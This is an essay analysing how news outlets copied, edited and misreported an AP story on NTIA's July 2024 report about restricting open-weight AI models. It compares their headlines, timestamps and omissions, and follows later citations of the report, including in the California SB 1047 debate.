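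Two California television stations, KEYT and KION, ran the story under the full headline, which ends "at least for now". KEYT filed it under "AP National News". KION published the same text twice, once under "AP California" and once under "AP National News". The duplicate suggests that KION's software took the story from two feeds without an editor noticing.

The AP's own web page for the story has not turned up, so the original headline has to be inferred from copies. KEYT and KION share a page layout and a comment policy, which suggests that they use the same publishing system, so their matching headlines are weak evidence. But the same headline also appears on RareJob, an online English school that turns AP stories into reading exercises, and on Straight Arrow News, an American news site. These outlets are unlikely to have written identical headlines independently, so the wording is almost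 certainly the AP's. None of the known copies includes a correction, although the AP could have issued one later that the outlets did not add.

### Two versions of the text

Fortune's copy, O'Brien's *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI* (2024), has the earliest timestamp of any copy, 5:35 AM Eastern. It lacks two paragraphs explaining the term "open-source" that appear in the copies at KEYT, KION, Newsday and PBS. The PBS copy is timestamped 2:02 PM.

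Fortune probably posted an early version, and the AP added the two paragraphs later. The grammar also suggests this order, since editors usually remove errors rather than introduce them. In Fortune's copy, O'Brien refers to developers such as OpenAI "who advocates" closing off their models, and to others, such as Mark Zuckerberg, "who has lobbied" for openness. The longer copies have "advocating" and "who have lobbied", which fit the plural nouns.

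RareJob's copy lacks the same two paragraphs as Fortune's and has the same faulty verbs. Fortune could have cut the paragraphs itself to save space, but two unconnected outlets seem unlikely to have made identical changes. RareJob also made some edits of its own, such as removing the word "Tuesday" and spelling out abbreviations for learners.

The longer text also appears in *White House Backs Open-Source AI* (2024), on the Indian news site Rediff Money. The page is stamped 19:00, with no time zone. If that is Indian time, it was 9:30 AM Eastern, and the AP had added the paragraphs within four hours of Fortune's posting. This order of events is likely but not certain, because a time stamp can show when an outlet first posted a page rather than when it last changed the text.

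Both versions contain O'Brien's sentence on monitoring. Fortune, PBS and Rediff rewrote the headline, but all three kept NTIA's main condition in the article.

### The headlines compared

The table sets the AP's headline and three rewritten ones beside the title that NTIA gave its own fact sheet.

| Outlet | Who speaks | What the headline covers | Is "for now" there? | Is monitoring there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
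| KEYT and KION (AP wording) | White House "says" | "Open-source" artificial intelligence, in quotation marks | Yes | No |
| PBS | White House "says" | Open-source AI, without quotation marks | Yes | No |
| Fortune | White House "says" | "Open source" AI, in quotation marks | Yes | No |
| Rediff Money | White House "backs" | Open-source AI, without quotation marks | Yes | No |
| NTIA fact sheet | NTIA report "calls for" | Open AI models | No | Yes |

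Every outlet that rewrote the headline kept the time limit. NTIA's own title left it out but mentioned monitoring, which none of the news headlines did. Someone who saw only the AP's headline would have known that the advice might change, but not that NTIA wanted the government to do anything in the meantime.

PBS dropped the quotation marks around "open-source" from its headline but included the paragraphs explaining that experts dispute the term. Fortune kept the quotation marks without explaining them.

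Rediff changed the meaning most. Its "backs" is stronger than "says no need to restrict", although O'Brien's first sentence, which describes the White House as "coming out in favor" of the technology, partly justifies the word. Rediff also added a two-sentence summary in which the White House argues that "potential benefits outweigh risks". NTIA had declined to make that judgement, and O'Brien did not report that it had made it. The closest statement in the article is Davidson's remark that there are "real benefits" in openness, which does not compare the benefits with the risks.

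No other copy has this summary, so someone at Rediff probably wrote it. Yet the disclaimer at the foot of the page describes the article as part of a "syndicated feed" and makes the original source responsible for its accuracy, so a reader who discovered the error would naturally blame the AP. Rediff's text is also missing many quotation marks, which makes some of NTIA's exact words look like O'Brien's paraphrase. Software probably removed them, since Davidson's first quotation has a closing mark but no opening one.

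### From advice to a "decision"

Other writers wrote their own articles instead of republishing O'Brien's. The most misleading appeared in Techopedia, where Tim Keary reported that the White House "decides not to implement any restrictions" for now and called this "the White House's decision". Keary left the time limit out of the headline, and by the end of the article he wrote that the government "will do nothing to restrict open-source AI development".

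In his Techopedia article, Keary names NTIA only when quoting Richard Bird, the security executive who thought the report depressing. Bird is also the only person who mentions anything like monitoring, and he mocks it. Readers would therefore have learned nothing from the article about the tests, audits and thresholds that NTIA proposed. Keary did not credit the AP, so the resemblance between the two headlines does not prove that he worked from O'Brien's story.

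RareJob used the AP's text, and its staff made the same mistake in a discussion question below the article. They asked whether students agree with "the White House's decision not to restrict open-source AI models". The article they gave to learners is accurate on this point.

Attributing the report to the White House makes it easier to mistake for a ruling, because "no need to restrict" sounds like one when it comes from the president's office. Naming the agency doesn't always prevent the mistake, as when Axios (2024) told its readers what NTIA "has decided".

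A different distortion appears on Allwork.Space, a site about working life. *The White House Supports Open-Source AI Development by Hiring 200 Experts* (Catacora, 2024) combined two unrelated pieces of news. The first was the NTIA report, which Catacora took from The Hill, a Washington news outlet, and described as "a strong stance in support" of open-source development. The second was a government recruitment drive that had brought in more than 200 specialists to work on AI across federal agencies, with a target of 500 by the end of fiscal 2025. The word "by" in the headline implies that the hiring was a way of supporting open-source AI, but nothing in the article connects the two. The article does include the call for continuous monitoring, which the headline omits.

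The same is true of the ZDNet article that Slashdot excerpted under a headline about a "White House report". The second sentence names NTIA, and the third gives the full recommendation, including the new capabilities for monitoring risk. Some reader comments still addressed the headline's version of events. One commenter concluded that the administration had no plan for AI and had published the report to look busy until the next president took over. Others argued about whether "open source" requires training data. These are the arguments one would expect from people who had read little beyond the title, but a few comments cannot show how most readers understood the article.

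### Reporters who worked from NTIA's material

Several newsrooms wrote their own accounts. FedScoop's headline, *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, was the most accurate because it names the right department and puts the monitoring first. Directly below it, FedScoop described the report as "ultimately inconclusive on whether restrictions are needed". The article also quotes both halves of NTIA's finding about the evidence, while O'Brien used only one.

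FedScoop saw the report before publication. O'Brien probably had advance information too, because he interviewed Davidson and his story appears, from Fortune's time stamp, to have been published before most offices in Washington opened. The difference in accuracy is therefore hard to explain by haste alone.

Nextgov also correctly attributed the report to NTIA, but its reporter wrote that NTIA had found the weights of all-purpose models "should be publicly available". That wording turns advice against restricting weights into advice that developers should publish them. The article covers monitoring better, describing the warning signs that NTIA wanted officials to track and quoting NTIA's admission that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

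The business magazine Entrepreneur credited the Department of Commerce in its headline and NTIA in its text. In *Revolutionary Tools*, Shibu summarised the conclusion as monitoring AI rather than restricting it. She gave no time limit for the advice against restrictions, but said the government should act if the evidence justified it. She also quoted a technology executive, Herb Hogue, who said that open-source models show the code they are built on. This is not necessarily true of open-weight models.

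The Australian Computer Society's *US govt argues in favour of open source AI* includes most of what the AP's headline left out. Its first sentence names NTIA, limits the advice to existing models and includes the warning that restrictions "may be needed in the future", though its headline still attributes the advice to the whole US government. *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024), from the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, likewise names the administration in its headline and NTIA in its first sentence. Reporters who wrote their own accounts were generally more reliable about who wrote the report than about what it recommended.

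### How widely the story spread

Straight Arrow News estimated the story's reach using data from Ground News, a company that groups articles about the same event and labels each outlet by its political leaning. It counted 16 sources, put left-leaning coverage at 76% and right-leaning coverage at 0%, and called the story a "Media Miss" by the right.

The two figures don't quite match. Twelve outlets out of 16 would be 75% and thirteen would be 81%, so the percentage must come from a different total. More importantly, 16 sources are not 16 separate pieces of reporting, and one reporter's article can look like broad coverage if an aggregator counts every outlet that posts the same AP text. The labels also describe the outlets rather than what they published, so a word-for-word AP copy counts as "left coverage" if it appears on a site that Ground News places on the left.

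The count suggests that Ground News had found no right-leaning outlets carrying the story when it made the tally. Such outlets may still have covered the report in articles that the company missed or grouped separately. The count also gives no reason for their absence, though a lack of interest in the subject would be surprising, since O'Brien ended his story with JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, who had spoken in favour of open-source AI.

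### Later references to the report

A large volunteer-written online encyclopaedia cites PBS's copy of the AP story in its entry on open-source AI, where it describes the July 2024 document as a report by the White House. The sentence correctly explains that there was not yet enough evidence for restrictions, but it does not mention monitoring or NTIA, although the PBS article names NTIA. The entry has other material from as late as September 2026, so the attribution was still there after the administration it referred to had left office.

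Policy writers needed the AP story less. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024), a paper on what open models could offer the US military, calls the NTIA report the Biden administration's "flagship report on the subject" and quotes NTIA's refusal to weigh the risks against the benefits. O'Brien's story does not contain that passage, so the paper must have drawn on the report itself or on another account of it. The paper also says the administration had neither endorsed restrictions nor ruled out future regulation, which is a fair description of its position at the time.

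The report also came up in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Developers of open-weight models feared the bill because it would have required them to be able to shut a model down, which is difficult once other people have copies. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. In the letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she argued that such "kill switches" would drive away entrepreneurs, who would not build products on a model that its developer could turn off.

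Lofgren acknowledged that the risks of open models might justify the precaution, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise" and cited NTIA in support. She named the agency correctly and included both "at this time" and the advice to monitor. But she overstated NTIA's finding by presenting the evidence as weighing against the precaution, when NTIA had thought it too weak to settle the question. Her letter shows that a careful reader could overstate the report without being misled by the AP's headline.

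*The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a note from the law firm Fenwick, was more cautious. It said NTIA had recommended that the government collect more evidence before regulating open models, and warned that California's SB 1047 could significantly affect the publication of model weights even though the bill was not specifically about them. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.
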